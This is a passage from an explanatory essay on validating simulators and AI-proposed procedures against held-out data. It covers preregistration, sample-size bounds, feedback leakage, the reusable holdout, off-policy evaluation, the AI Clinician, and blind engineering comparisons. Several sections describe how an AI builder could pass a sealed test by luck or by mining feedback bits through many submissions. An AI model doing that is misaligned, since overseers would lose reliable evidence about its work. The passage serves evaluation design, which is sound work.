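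If the overseers wrote the scoring rule after seeing the results, they could find a reason to exclude a rotor with an inconvenient result, or choose a tolerance of 12 per cent because it suited the results. Scientists call fixing the method in advance preregistration. In *The reusable holdout*, Hardt (2015) calls it too restrictive in general, because modern data analysis depends on looking at the data and adjusting the question. That is a fair objection for exploratory research, but the overseers of a safety test already know their question and want the restriction.

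Suppose the simulator meets all four conditions, with no misses, an average error 40 per cent lower than the baseline's, and 53 ranges that contain the measured speed. The overseers can then ask what they can infer from 60 successes in a row.

### How many cases the test needs

Let p be the simulator's true miss rate, the share of all rotors of this kind on which it would miss. If the cases are independent, the probability that it gets through n cases without a miss is (1 − p)ⁿ. The overseers want at most a 5 per cent chance of accepting a simulator with a miss rate above 5 per cent, so they need the smallest n for which 0.95ⁿ is no more than 0.05. This requires n to be at least ln 0.05 / ln 0.95, or about 58.4, so they need 59 cases.

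Fifty-nine cases without a miss support, at 95 per cent confidence, the claim that the simulator misses at most 5 per cent of the time. This means that a simulator with a miss rate above 5 per cent would pass such a test less than one time in 20. It does not mean that the claim has a 95 per cent chance of being true, which would also depend on how plausible the simulator was beforehand.

For small miss rates, the number of cases needed is roughly 3 divided by the rate. Showing that the rate is below 1 per cent takes 299 cases, and showing that it is below one in 1,000 takes 2,995. Few laboratories have burst that many rotors, so a test of this kind can seldom establish on its own that dangerous overestimates are very rare.

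The zero-miss rule also rejects many good simulators. A simulator with a miss rate of 1 per cent has only a 55 per cent chance of having no misses on 60 rotors. The overseers can allow one miss and keep the same 5 per cent limit and confidence, but they would need 93 rotors. They have to make that choice before the test as well.

All these numbers apply only to cases that come from the same population as the tested ones, with both effectively chosen at random. That population did not include carbon-fibre rotors. The calculation also assumes that the cases are independent. If the 60 rotors came from 20 batches of metal and all rotors in a batch tended to succeed or fail together, the test would provide little more evidence than 20 independent cases, and 20 successes support only an upper limit of 14 per cent on the failure rate.

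### What repeated attempts do

A simulator with a miss rate of 10 per cent passes the 60-rotor test with a probability of only 0.9⁶⁰, or 0.0018. But if an AI submits 1,000 simulators of that quality, and their misses are independent, the probability that all of them fail is (1 − 0.0018)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 17 per cent, so the probability that at least one passes is about 83 per cent. Real versions of one program usually share mistakes, which makes a lucky pass less likely, but an AI can write far more than 1,000 versions.

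The overseers can compensate by using more cases. The chance that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their separate chances, even if the events are not independent. If 1,000 simulators all have miss rates above 5 per cent, the chance that any of them gets through n cases without a miss is at most 1,000 × 0.95ⁿ, which falls below 0.05 at 194 cases. The other conditions in the pass rule can only make passing harder, so the limit still holds.

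The calculation still holds if the builders change each version after hearing that the last one failed, as long as the custodian says only "pass" or "fail" and stops at the first pass. Every reply before the final one is then "fail", so the builders could in principle have written down all 1,000 submissions before the test began. The tenth, for example, is whatever they would submit after nine failures.

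More detailed replies reveal much more about the sealed rotors. A custodian who reports the number of misses among 60 rotors gives one of 61 possible answers, which is almost 6 bits of information, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. The builder can change one constant, see whether the count falls, keep the change if it does, and go on to the next constant. This gradually fits the simulator to the sealed rotors, even though the builder never sees a bursting speed. Seventeen such replies total just over 100 bits. A custodian who says which rotors missed can reveal up to 60 bits in a single reply.

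Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, prove a general limit on this damage. A builder who receives k bits of feedback could have received at most 2ᵏ different messages, and so could submit at most 2ᵏ different simulators. Each bad simulator has at most a 0.95ⁿ chance of passing a test of n cases by luck, so the total chance of a lucky pass is at most 2ᵏ × 0.95ⁿ. With 100 bits, there are up to 1.3 × 10³⁰ possible submissions, and the test needs 1,410 cases to keep the total chance below 5%. Each extra bit adds about 13.5 cases.

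The table gives the number of cases the overseers need at 95 per cent confidence. Its last column gives the strongest claim they can make with only the 60 rotors if the final simulator has no misses.

| Feedback before the final pass | Submissions to cover | Cases needed for a 5% limit | Limit that 60 cases support |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, a single attempt | 1 | 59 | 4.9% |
| "Fail" only, up to 10 attempts | 10 | 104 | 8.5% |
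| "Fail" only, up to 1,000 attempts | 1,000 | 194 | 15% |
| 100 bits | 2¹⁰⁰ | 1,410 | 70% |

The bound for 100 bits is a worst case. A builder who used the feedback only to fix genuine mistakes would weaken the test far less, but the overseers cannot tell from the score how the builder used the feedback.

With 60 held-out rotors, it is sensible to allow only one attempt. The builders can practise as often as they like on the 140 open rotors and submit a version only when they are ready to have it judged. If it fails, the custodian can tell them which rotors it missed, but should then move all 60 into the open set and find new held-out cases. If there are no new cases, the custodian can instead tell them only that it failed and allow a second attempt. A pass on that attempt supports a limit of about 6 per cent. Any report of the result should include the number of attempts.

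### The reusable holdout

Dwork and colleagues wanted to let analysts consult a holdout, or set of held-out cases, many times without making its results unreliable, and they began with an experiment that shows how easily that happens. They generated 20,000 artificial records, each with 10,000 random numbers and a random label of plus or minus one, and put half of the records in a holdout. The numbers were unrelated to the labels, so no method could truly predict the labels more than 50 per cent of the time. Their imaginary analyst kept only the columns of numbers whose correlation with the label had the same sign in both halves and was not too small, then predicted each label by a vote among the 500 columns with the strongest correlations.

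The resulting program was right more than 63 per cent of the time on both the training half and the holdout, but only 50 per cent of the time on fresh records. The analyst had used the holdout to check each column before using it again to score the finished program. Each of the 500 columns was therefore kept partly because of a small chance pattern in the holdout, and together these patterns inflated the program's holdout score.

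In the reusable holdout, the analyst can query the held-out data only through a program called Thresholdout. Suppose the builder of the rotor simulator asks for what share of rotors the simulator is within 5 per cent of the measured speed. Thresholdout calculates this share separately for the open and the held-out rotors. If the shares differ by less than a threshold, such as 4 percentage points, it returns the open share, so the builder learns only that the two are close. If they differ by more, it returns the held-out share with some random noise and deducts one from a fixed budget. When the budget runs out, it returns no more results. Thresholdout also adds noise to the threshold so that the builder cannot work out the held-out share exactly.

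The noise comes from differential privacy, a method that computer scientists developed to protect people whose records are in a database. It limits how much any single case can influence an answer, so the builder learns little from the answers about the quirks of particular cases. Thresholdout can confirm a very large number of results as long as few of them trigger a correction. *The Generic Holdout* (2018), which proposes an alternative, points out that the number of bad hypotheses Thresholdout can handle grows only with the square of the number of held-out cases.

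In the experiment with random labels, Thresholdout prevented the overfitting, but the accuracy it reported could be off by up to 4 percentage points because of the threshold. When Dwork and colleagues added 20 columns that really were related to the label, the analyst still found a good program, and the reported accuracy was still reliable.

The method also needs a great deal of data. If the overseers want answers to 1,000 questions, all within 10 percentage points of the truth, with 95 per cent reliability, the constants in the proof imply that they need about 1.7 million held-out cases, even with the smallest possible budget. Dwork and colleagues used looser settings in their experiments than the proof requires, and 10,000 held-out records were enough. Sixty rotors are too few, because one rotor changes a share by 1.7 percentage points, and noise large enough to hide that change would also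 hide most of the differences that the builder wants to know about. The reusable holdout suits a simulator with a very large record, such as one that predicts the hourly output of thousands of wind turbines.

### What happened to trading strategies

Finance offers evidence of what happens when people can test their ideas on past data as often as they like. Traders test a strategy with a backtest, a calculation of what it would have earned at past prices. The usual score is the Sharpe ratio, the strategy's return above that of a risk-free investment, divided by the standard deviation of the strategy's returns. A fund that returns 10 per cent a year when a risk-free investment returns 4 per cent, with a standard deviation of 12 per cent, has a Sharpe ratio of 0.5.

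Testing many strategies can easily produce a high Sharpe ratio by accident. Over five years, the measured annual ratio of a worthless strategy scatters around zero with a standard deviation of about 1/√5, or 0.45. The best of 45 independent strategies of this kind will have a ratio of about 1 on average, which is about 2.2 standard deviations above zero. Bailey, Ger and colleagues (2014) also give the figure of 45 in *Statistical Overfitting and Backtest Performance*. They built a program that looks for the best monthly trading rule on random prices, which contain no real pattern. Over 400 runs, the Sharpe ratios of the winning rules centred on 0.9 for the prices used to choose them and on zero for new prices.

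Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014) warn in *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism* that a holdout does not control for the number of trials. Someone who tries enough strategies will find a worthless one that does well on both the data used to develop it and the withheld data. Financial analysts and academics rarely report how many versions they tried, so investors cannot judge how much of a good backtest is luck.

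Two studies compared backtests with what happened afterwards. Wiecki, Campbell and colleagues (2016), in *All that Glitters Is Not Gold*, examined 888 strategies from Quantopian, a website where members of the public wrote and tested trading programs. Each strategy had at least six months of results from after its author had finished it. Common backtest measures such as the Sharpe ratio explained less than 2.5 per cent of the variation in these later results (R² < 0.025). The more backtests an author had run, the further the later results fell short of the backtest. Measures of risk such as volatility predicted later results better than the Sharpe ratio did, and a machine-learning model that combined many features of a backtest reached an R² of 0.17.

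In the discussion below the paper, one user described how he had won Quantopian's first contest. He searched the web for lists of shares that had done well during the backtest period and put them in his strategy. The strategy did very well for the month of the contest and then failed.

The other study, by Antti Suhonen, Matthias Lennkh and Fabrice Perez, examined 215 strategies that 15 investment banks had promoted to clients. The banks generally could not change a strategy's rules after its launch. According to Alpha Architect's *Quantifying Backtest Overfitting in Alternative Beta Strategies* (2016), a summary of their paper, the median Sharpe ratio was 1.20 in the backtests and 0.31 in live trading, and the median fall was 73 per cent. The ratios of the most complex strategies fell by over 30 percentage points more than those of the simplest. Mathematical Investor's *Backtest overfitting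 in smart beta investments* (2017) reports that only 18 of the 215 strategies did better live than in the backtest and that 65 had negative ratios. The median fall was still 62 per cent when the researchers compared only the three years on either side of each launch, so the financial crash of 2008–2009 does not explain the result.

These figures do not predict how far a rotor simulator's score would fall. Markets change, and a profitable strategy may stop working because other traders copy it, whereas the strength of steel does not depend on what engineers know about it. The trading strategies also had more opportunity to overfit than a simulator would in a sealed test. Users could see the whole price history while they tuned their rules, and the backtest then scored the rules on that same history. The builder of the rotor simulator has never seen the 60 bursting speeds and gets one attempt.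 Wiecki advised Quantopian's users to keep back the most recent six months of prices, run the strategy on them once at the end, and discard the idea if it did badly. The site did not stop users from running it again, but the custodian of the rotor archive can refuse a second attempt.

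## Testing a procedure when the record shows only what was done

A rotor bursts at the same speed whatever an AI recommends, so each held-out rotor's burst speed can be compared directly with the simulator's prediction. A procedure, meaning a rule for what to do in each situation, is harder to test because the record contains only the outcomes of the actions people took. If the AI would have acted differently in a past case, nobody knows how that case would have ended.

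Suppose a company that runs flywheels has a log of 1,000 vibration alarms. For each alarm, the log records whether a technician rebalanced the rotor or left it running, and whether the rotor failed within a year. An AI proposes a new rule for responding to alarms. As with the bursting speeds, the overseers can seal the failure records, have a simulator predict the failures, and compare its predictions with the records. But they can check only its predictions for the action the technician chose.

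The technicians mostly rebalanced rotors that were shaking badly, and those rotors are more likely to fail whether or not they are rebalanced. Statisticians call this confounding, which means that something influences both the choice of action and the outcome.

| Vibration | Technician's choice | Alarms | Failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | Rebalanced | 400 | 80 | 20% |
| Severe | Left running | 100 | 40 | 40% |
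| Mild | Rebalanced | 100 | 2 | 2% |
| Mild | Left running | 400 | 20 | 5% |

Rebalancing cut the failure rate by at least half in both groups. But overall, 16.4 per cent of the rebalanced rotors failed (82 of 500), compared with 12 per cent of the others (60 of 500), so anyone who ignored the vibration would conclude that rebalancing does harm.

### How a simulator can pass and still give bad advice

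Now suppose the technicians judged the vibration by ear and never wrote it down. A simulator built from their log would predict a failure rate of 16.4 per cent for rebalanced rotors and 12 per cent for the rest. The failure rates in held-out alarms from the same company would match these predictions, apart from chance variation, so the simulator would pass the test.

An AI that relied on this simulator would recommend never rebalancing and would predict a failure rate of 12 per cent. If the technicians followed this advice, the true rate would be 22.5 per cent, the average of 40 and 5, compared with 14.2 per cent under their existing practice. Sealing the outcomes and allowing a single attempt would not prevent this mistake, because the test covers only the choices the technicians actually made, and the simulator predicts the outcomes of those correctly.

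### Reweighting the record

Off-policy evaluation uses records made under other procedures to estimate how well a new procedure would have performed. The name comes from reinforcement learning, a branch of AI in which a program learns which actions lead to the highest score. Researchers in that field call a procedure a policy. The basic method, importance weighting, gives more weight to past cases in which people did what the new procedure would have done, especially if they rarely chose that action.

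Let x be the recorded condition of a case, a the action and r(x, a) the average outcome of that action in that condition. The technicians take action a with probability b(a|x), and the new procedure would take it with probability e(a|x). If P(x) is the share of cases in condition x, the average outcome V under the new procedure is a sum over all conditions and actions:

V = Σ P(x) × e(a|x) × r(x, a)

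Multiplying and dividing by b(a|x) gives

V = Σ P(x) × b(a|x) × [e(a|x) / b(a|x)] × r(x, a)

The product P(x) × b(a|x) is how often condition x and action a occur together in the record. V is therefore the average over the recorded cases after multiplying each outcome by the weight e(a|x)/b(a|x).

To evaluate a rule of always rebalancing, the overseers need to know how likely the technicians were to rebalance each kind of case. The technicians rebalanced 80 per cent of the severe cases, so each of those gets a weight of 1/0.8, or 1.25. They rebalanced 20 per cent of the mild cases, so each of those gets a weight of 1/0.2, or 5. Rotors that they left running get a weight of zero. There were 80 failures among the rebalanced severe cases and 2 among the rebalanced mild ones, so the weighted number of failures is 80 × 1.25 + 2 × 5, or 110 in 1,000. The estimated failure rate of 11 per cent is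 correct, since it is the average of the rates after rebalancing, which are 20 per cent for severe cases and 2 per cent for mild ones.

The method depends on two conditions. First, in every situation, people must sometimes have taken the action that the new procedure calls for. If no technician had ever left a badly shaking rotor running, b would be zero for that action and the log would contain no evidence of its results. Second, x must include everything that influenced both the choice and the outcome. Without the vibration levels, every rebalanced rotor would get a weight of 2, and the estimate for always rebalancing would be 16.4 per cent, the same wrong figure as before.

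No calculation on the data can confirm the second condition. In *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) say that people who know the field have to judge whether the record includes all the important factors. For the flywheels, the overseers would need to ask the technicians how they decided.

### Long procedures leave few usable cases

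When a procedure involves a series of decisions, as many do, the weight of a case is the product of the ratios for all its steps. Suppose a start-up procedure has ten yes-or-no decisions, and operators have chosen each option half the time. A fixed new procedure specifies one option at every step, so a past case matches it throughout with probability (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024. Only about 10 of 10,000 past cases will match. Each of those gets a weight of 1,024, and the rest get zero.

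If exactly ten cases match and eight of them succeeded, the estimated success rate is 8 × 1,024 / 10,000, or 82 per cent. If all ten succeeded, the estimate is 102 per cent, which is impossible. Analysts often avoid this by dividing by the sum of the weights instead of the number of cases, a method called weighted importance sampling. Here that gives the success rate among the ten matching cases. The method can introduce some bias, and with only ten cases the estimate will typically be off by about 13 percentage points if the true success rate is 80 per cent. With 20 decisions instead of ten, there is only about one chance in 100 that any of the 10,000 cases will match.

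Procedures close to existing practice are much easier to evaluate. If the new procedure specifies only two of the ten decisions and leaves the rest to the operators, about 2,500 past cases match. Gottesman and colleagues therefore advise researchers to stay close to what doctors already do, and they don't expect historical data to reveal an excellent treatment that no doctor has tried. This is a serious restriction for anyone who wants an AI to propose something new.

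A simulator can evaluate any procedure because it fills gaps in the record with assumptions. "Doubly robust" methods start from the simulator's prediction and correct it using its weighted errors on cases where the operators did what the procedure would have done. These methods work if either the simulator or the estimated probabilities of the operators' choices are right, but an unrecorded reason for those choices can bias both. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (Zhao, 2026), a review of the field, recommends reporting several estimators but warns that agreement among them does not show that their shared assumptions are true.

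### The AI Clinician

The best-known attempt to test an AI's procedure on past records concerns sepsis, a severe infection that damages the organs. Doctors treat it with intravenous fluids and with vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, but they disagree about how much of each to give. *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018) used reinforcement learning to find better doses. Its system, the AI Clinician, sorted patients into 750 states and chose one of 25 combinations of doses every four hours.

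The researchers developed the AI Clinician on about 17,000 intensive-care admissions to one hospital and tested it on about 79,000 admissions to 128 others. On a scale from −100 to +100, where higher values mean better survival, weighted importance sampling gave the AI Clinician's choices a median value of 84.5 and the doctors' choices 56.9. Mortality was also lowest among patients whose doctors happened to give the doses that the AI recommended. None of the development data came from the test hospitals, so this was a strong result by the usual standards of a held-out test.

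Gottesman and colleagues had described what can go wrong with such results five months before the AI Clinician article appeared, in a study that shared three authors with it. They developed a similar procedure using data from 19,275 sepsis patients, withholding 3,855 of them from training for each test. On average, only 25 of the 3,855 had received the treatment recommended by the procedure throughout. Those patients' records covered an average of 3.7 four-hour periods, compared with 13 for all patients. Even a procedure that always made the doctors' most common choice matched the treatment of only 167 patients throughout.

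One of the weighted estimators ranked a procedure of never giving fluids or vasopressors above all the others, including the doctors' own, because the only patients who matched it had received neither treatment and were less ill from the start. A learned model of how patients respond also gave an implausible estimate. It put the new procedure's value at about 70, although saving every patient would have been worth only about 50 if their stays had kept their usual length.

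Gottesman and colleagues also tested the argument from matching doses by plotting mortality against the gap between the recommended dose and the dose given. Mortality was lowest where the gap was zero, but the same was true for a procedure that chose doses at random and for one that never treated anyone. Sicker patients receive larger doses and die more often, so almost any procedure that mostly recommends small doses will seem to save lives. The low mortality among patients who received the AI Clinician's recommended doses is therefore weak evidence that the recommendations were good.

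Russell Jeter and colleagues criticised the AI Clinician in 2019, partly because a policy of giving no drugs scored higher than the doctors in most runs. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues replied in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019). They agreed that the no-drug estimate covered only the healthiest patients, but denied that the same bias explained the AI's score, since the AI gave more vasopressors than the doctors did. They added that the AI avoided rare treatments, as doctors had chosen the recommended treatment more than 5 per cent of the time in 513 of the 750 states.

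That reply is only partly convincing, since a sequence of common choices can be very rare. If doctors had agreed with the AI half the time, they would have agreed 13 times in a row in only about one stay in 8,000. Komorowski and colleagues called the system "nowhere near ready" to recommend doses directly to patients as a medical device, and said that it needed testing on new patients first.

The reply also reports a successful check of a simulator. Across 2.5 million simulated courses of illness under the doctors' own choices, the predicted mortality was 22.47 per cent, and the actual figure was 22.5 per cent. This is very accurate, but the flywheel simulator that recommended never rebalancing had the same kind of success. The reply's simulator reproduced the results of existing practice, but nobody had results from the AI's doses to check its predictions for those doses.

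### What later medical studies found

Researchers also found this problem in later systems. In *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis*, Liu, Greenstein and colleagues (2021) found that the learned procedures were biased against aggressive treatment, because the patients who received the most treatment were also the most likely to die. They tried to reduce the bias and to mark treatments that were rare in the data. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023) studied whether clinicians accept an AI's advice on sepsis, using recommendations from a version of the AI Clinician. The paper cautions that nobody can compute the accuracy of such a procedure from past data, because nobody has observed the outcomes of following it.

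A more recent example shows how confounding can enter through the definition of success. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (Rhee, 2026), a preprint by one researcher at a South Korean company, examined 44,894 stroke patients from 20 hospitals. An AI learned to choose among six drug strategies for preventing another stroke. The main measure of success was disability three months later. The scale spanned about 1.4 points from the best result to death, and the AI's choices scored 0.0069 better than the doctors'. After Rhee added a penalty for patients who got worse within the first three days, the apparent gain was 0.0101, and chance alone would produce a gap that large about twice in 10,000 tries.

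However, disability after three months depends heavily on how ill the patient was on arrival. Rhee trained a model to predict disability from facts known before treatment, which explained 70 per cent of the variation. When he scored the procedure only on the difference between actual and predicted disability, and adjusted the penalty in the same way, the gain fell to 0.0025, which could easily be due to chance. A standard check for hidden confounders had made the earlier result look reliable because it does not cover a measure of success that partly reflects the original illness.

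The adjusted figure leaves little reason to believe that the AI's choices were better, though it doesn't prove that they weren't, because the adjustment may also remove part of a real benefit. Rhee could not rely on importance weighting instead, because the effective sample was only 0.21 per cent of the patients, or about 94 people.

Zhao's review found that most studies of this kind still estimate results from past data, and that few test a procedure on new patients. Zhao considers testing on past data a legitimate early stage of research, useful for discarding procedures that the data cannot support, but objects when researchers describe good results from it as better care. He also suggests treating the difference between the new procedure and past practice as a sign of how much of the proposal remains untested.

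### Hiding the treatment from the simulator

Overseers can test whether a simulator's accuracy depends on the action by hiding the action from it. *Does Your Trial Simulator Know What the Drug Does?* (Koyun, 2026) applies this test to clinical trials. The study is a single-author preprint, so its figures need independent confirmation, but the method is useful even if the figures turn out to be wrong.

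Koyun collected results from ClinicalTrials.gov, the American registry of clinical trials, and made 9,996 comparisons from 7,207 trials. Each comparison is the outcome in the treated group minus the outcome in a comparison group, which often received a placebo. If 45 per cent of the treated group and 30 per cent of the comparison group recovered, the simulator has to predict a difference of 15 percentage points. The simulator was trained on results posted before 2023 and tested on later ones. The main test used 878 comparisons with yes-or-no outcomes such as recovery.

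Koyun then trained a second copy of the simulator on the same trials, but withheld the name and description of the treatment. This "blind" copy still saw the disease, the patients, the outcome measure and the type of comparison group. Interventional skill is the share of the blind copy's squared error that the full simulator removes:

interventional skill = 1 − (full simulator's mean squared error / blind copy's mean squared error)

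A value of 1 would mean perfect predictions, and zero would mean that knowing the treatment did not improve them. A negative value means that knowing the treatment made the simulator's predictions worse.

The full simulator removed 21 per cent of the error of a baseline that always predicted the average difference, while the blind copy removed 30 per cent. Without the blind copy, the 21 per cent would have looked like evidence that the simulator had learned something about drugs. Comparing the remaining errors, 0.79 and 0.70, gives an interventional skill of −0.12, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.21 to −0.05. Koyun attributes most of this negative value to the way the simulator encoded text. Other encodings gave values between −0.05 and −0.01, so the safer reading is that the simulator learned nothing useful about the treatments. Its accuracy came from other patterns, such as how large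 a difference trials of a certain disease usually report.

Language models given the trial's protocol did somewhat better. Claude Sonnet 5 removed 57 per cent of the baseline's error with the treatment shown and 46 per cent with it hidden, for an interventional skill of 0.20. Random variation in the trials limits the possible score to about 0.82. Two smaller models scored 0.08, barely distinguishable from zero. When Koyun swapped the descriptions of the two groups, Claude Sonnet 5 reversed the sign of its prediction in 86 per cent of the comparisons where it had predicted a clear difference, compared with 7 per cent for the registry simulator. Claude Sonnet 5's 90 per cent ranges were too narrow, containing the true difference only 70 per cent of the time.

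The blind prompts still contained clues to the hidden drug. From the remaining text, a small language model correctly identified the drug's class in 45 per cent of cases, compared with 2 per cent by chance. A trial's entry requirements often make the kind of treatment obvious. Interventional skill therefore understates a simulator's general knowledge of treatments, because it excludes whatever the blind copy could infer.

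The language models may have succeeded by remembering trial results. Claude Sonnet 5 could have read about any of the tested trials during training, so Koyun used Llama 3.1 70B, an older model with a training cutoff of December 2023. Llama's interventional skill was 0.01 (interval −0.10 to 0.12) on 217 comparisons from trials that finished and reported after that date, and 0.10 on the rest. The lower score on the later trials suggests memorisation, but the difference could easily be chance.

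The overseers could apply the same method to the flywheel simulator by training a copy without data on whether the technician rebalanced the rotor. They would have to be careful with an ordinary log that omits the vibration level, because the technician's choice is a clue to that level. A simulator trained with the choice therefore predicts failures slightly better than the copy, even though it gets the effect of rebalancing backwards. Koyun mostly avoids this problem because treatment was assigned at random in 96 per cent of the yes-or-no test comparisons.

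### Actions that are missing from the record

Importance weighting cannot evaluate an action that nobody has taken. A simulator can still predict the action's effects, but only if its builders assume what the action would do. *RehearsalBench* (Siddiqui and Perera, 2026), for example, simulates bank call centres to test how well language models choose changes, such as a new staff rota or an AI voice agent that answers calls, and predict their effects.

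The researchers fitted the simulator to one bank's calls from January to June 1999, then tested it on that bank's calls from July to December and on another bank's records from 2001 to 2003. In both tests, they gave the simulator the arrival times of the calls and the number of staff, and compared its waiting times and abandoned calls with the real ones. They state that it reproduced the overall outcomes, but give no error figures. The tests support predictions about changes to staffing and opening hours fairly well, because those changes affect only how quickly someone answers the existing calls.

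No bank had AI voice agents in 1999, so Siddiqui and Perera had to rely on assumptions to add them to their simulator. The simulated agent handles between 14 and 36 per cent of calls without staff, a range based on a 2024 customer survey. Calls that it fails to resolve take staff up to 90 seconds longer. Siddiqui and Perera assumed wide ranges for quantities that nobody had published, such as the share of callers who would agree to talk to the agent. The old call records can't confirm any of these figures, so even a perfect score on the second half of 1999 would not have made them more likely to be true.

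In one of the main results, language models from every developer in the test predicted that a voice agent would increase repeat calls by 0.46 to 0.58 percentage points, while the simulator's figure was 0.10. Siddiqui and Perera describe this as a five-fold overestimate, but the simulator's figure could equally be too low, because it is an assumption and did not come from a real call centre. They themselves mention the Commonwealth Bank of Australia, which announced in July 2025 that a voice bot would replace 45 jobs and reversed the decision in August, after the staff union reported that calls were increasing.

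Siddiqui and Perera also gave language models 33 real organisational changes, with names and dates disguised, and asked them to predict the effects. Sixteen concerned software teams that had adopted AI coding tools, eleven concerned call centres, and six came from randomised workplace trials. The ranking of 12 models on these changes agreed closely with their ranking in the simulator. The rank correlation was 0.92 (1 is perfect agreement), with a 95 per cent interval from 0.50 to 0.92. In 89 per cent of pairs of models, the one that did better in the simulator also did better on the real changes.

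The 33 changes test the language models rather than the simulator, which played no part in predicting them. A high correlation means that a model which forecasts well in the simulated banks tends to forecast well elsewhere, but the simulated effects could still be the wrong size. The correlation fell to 0.73 when the researchers left out the two changes at one American bank, and some of the agreement may come from how well the models estimated their own uncertainty. A company that wanted to use the simulator to plan a voice agent would still need results from call centres that had installed one.

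### Records that contain experiments

The best remedy is a record in which chance, rather than someone's judgement, decided at least some of the actions. If the flywheel company had once tossed a coin after each alarm to decide whether to rebalance, the rebalanced and unrebalanced groups would have had about the same share of severe cases. The difference in their failure rates would then measure the effect of rebalancing, even if nobody had recorded the vibration. The overseers would also know exactly the probabilities needed for importance weighting. Some health apps already produce such records because they randomly decide whether to send a message, many times for each user.

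An experiment also allows a much harder held-out test, in which the builders see only the untreated group and have to predict the treated group's outcomes. The economists Petra Todd and Kenneth Wolpin ran this test in 2006 on PROGRESA, a Mexican programme that paid poor rural families to keep their children in school. The government had chosen at random which villages would receive the payments first. Todd and Wolpin built a model of how parents decide about their children's school and work, and fitted it using only data from before the payments began.

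No family in those data had received a school payment, so Todd and Wolpin estimated the effect of payments from differences in children's wages between places. A child who goes to school gives up a wage, so they could treat a payment for attendance as similar to a fall in that wage. The model's predictions were broadly in line with the effects measured in the experiment. They then used the model to look for a better schedule of payments and found one that, according to the model, would produce more schooling for about the same cost. The experiment supports that prediction only indirectly, since no village had tried the new schedule.

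For a flywheel simulator, the equivalent test would be to build it from physics and data on rotors that the technicians had left running, then predict the failure rate of a randomly chosen group that they had rebalanced. A simulator that had merely learned which rotors tend to fail could predict the difference in failure rate between the rebalanced rotors and those left running only by luck.

Most records contain no experiment, but researchers have measured how closely estimates from such records match those from experiments. The American project RCT-DUPLICATE used insurance claims to imitate randomised drug trials. Its researchers chose patients, treatments and outcomes in the claims to resemble each trial as closely as they could, then compared the two estimates of the drug's effect. In their 2023 results for 32 trials, the correlation between the estimates was 0.82. It was 0.93 for the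 16 trials they could imitate closely with the claims data and 0.53 for the other 16. The researchers made this division after the main analysis, so the contrast may be somewhat exaggerated.

These figures are encouraging for careful studies of treatments that doctors already use, but they are much less informative about an AI that searches through thousands of possible procedures. As Koyun points out, RCT-DUPLICATE compares one study with one trial at a time, and experts designed each study around a particular drug. Also, the patients in the claims data had taken the drugs, whereas an AI may recommend a sequence of actions that hardly anyone has followed.

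The overseers of the flywheels should therefore first look for alarms where the choice between rebalancing and waiting had little to do with the rotor's condition. Perhaps one site had no technician on weekends and left every rotor running until Monday, or a shortage of parts prevented rebalancing for a month. These cases are not as good as random assignment, because weekend rotors may carry a different load, but the technicians' judgement can't have influenced the choice. The overseers can hold out these cases and check whether the simulator predicts the difference in outcomes between rebalancing and waiting. They should also run the whole evaluation on a few plainly bad procedures, such as never rebalancing a rotor or choosing at random. If a bad procedure scores as well as the AI's proposal, the evaluation is useless for choosing between them, and the overseers will need a small new trial.

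## Testing predictions about physical designs

An engineer sets the speed of a wind tunnel without regard to how well the machine inside is likely to perform. Records of physical tests therefore largely avoid the confounding that spoiled the technicians' log of vibration alarms. The engineer can also measure the conditions and repeat the test a week later, whereas a doctor cannot treat the same patient twice from the same starting point. Logs of machines in ordinary service are more prone to confounding than test records, because operators decide when to run the machines hard.

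Known physical laws also rule out many wrong predictions before anyone checks the historical data. For example, a wind turbine in open air can capture at most 16/27, or about 59 per cent, of the energy in the wind that would otherwise pass through the circle its blades sweep. If a simulator predicts 70 per cent, overseers can reject it without testing it on past cases. No law this precise governs how patients respond to a drug.

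However, full-size tests of large machines are expensive, so they are rare. *Benchmark Simulations of Rotor Aerodynamics on the IEA Wind 15MW RWT* (2026) compares 30 programs on a standard design for a very large turbine, but nobody has measurements of that turbine to check them against. Trials on tokamaks, the ring-shaped machines used in fusion research, are also scarce. Engineers often test a small copy instead, but air flows differently around a small blade, so a simulator's error on the copy may not match its error at full size. The simulator may also need facts that nobody recorded, and someone then has to decide how to fill the gaps.

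### The NREL blind comparison

In 2000, the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory (NREL) ran a blind test of the programs that engineers used to design wind turbines. *NREL Unsteady Aerodynamics Experiment in the NASA-Ames Wind Tunnel* (Simms, Schreck and colleagues, 2001) describes how it worked. NREL had studied its research turbine outdoors for more than ten years, but the wind there never held steady. So it moved the turbine, with its 10-metre rotor, into a NASA wind tunnel with a test section 24 metres high and 37 metres wide. The wind speed there typically stayed within 0.1 metres per second of its target. A system on board the turbine recalibrated the blades' 155 pressure sensors every half-hour, and readings taken a week apart were almost identical. By May 2000, NREL had data for more than 1,700 test conditions.

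Before releasing any of these data, NREL invited experts to predict what had happened in 20 of the conditions. Thirty experts from 18 organisations took part, using 19 modelling tools. They received the same detailed description of the turbine, which gave them far more information than a designer would have about a machine that nobody had built. NREL presented their predictions alongside the measurements at a meeting that December. It published the results without names to spare the participants embarrassment.

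The hardest conditions involved stall. A turbine blade, like an aircraft wing, gets its lift from air that follows its curved surface. The blade stalls when air meets it at too steep an angle, which for the NREL blade was above about 15 degrees. The flow then breaks away from the surface, and the forces become irregular and hard to calculate. When a blade turns at a constant speed, a stronger wind meets it at a steeper angle, so stall spreads along the blade as the wind rises. No part of the NREL blade stalled in a wind of 7 metres per second, but most of it did at 20 metres per second.

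When the turbine faced straight into a steady wind and its blades did not stall, which the participants expected to be an easy case, their predictions of its power ranged from 25 to 175 per cent of the measured value, and those of the force bending the blades from 85 to 150 per cent. In stall, the power predictions ranged from 30 to 275 per cent. The participants could not easily blame the measurements, which often fell near the middle of the predictions. An average of all the predictions would therefore often have been close to the measured values, but it would not have helped a designer who had only one of the programs.

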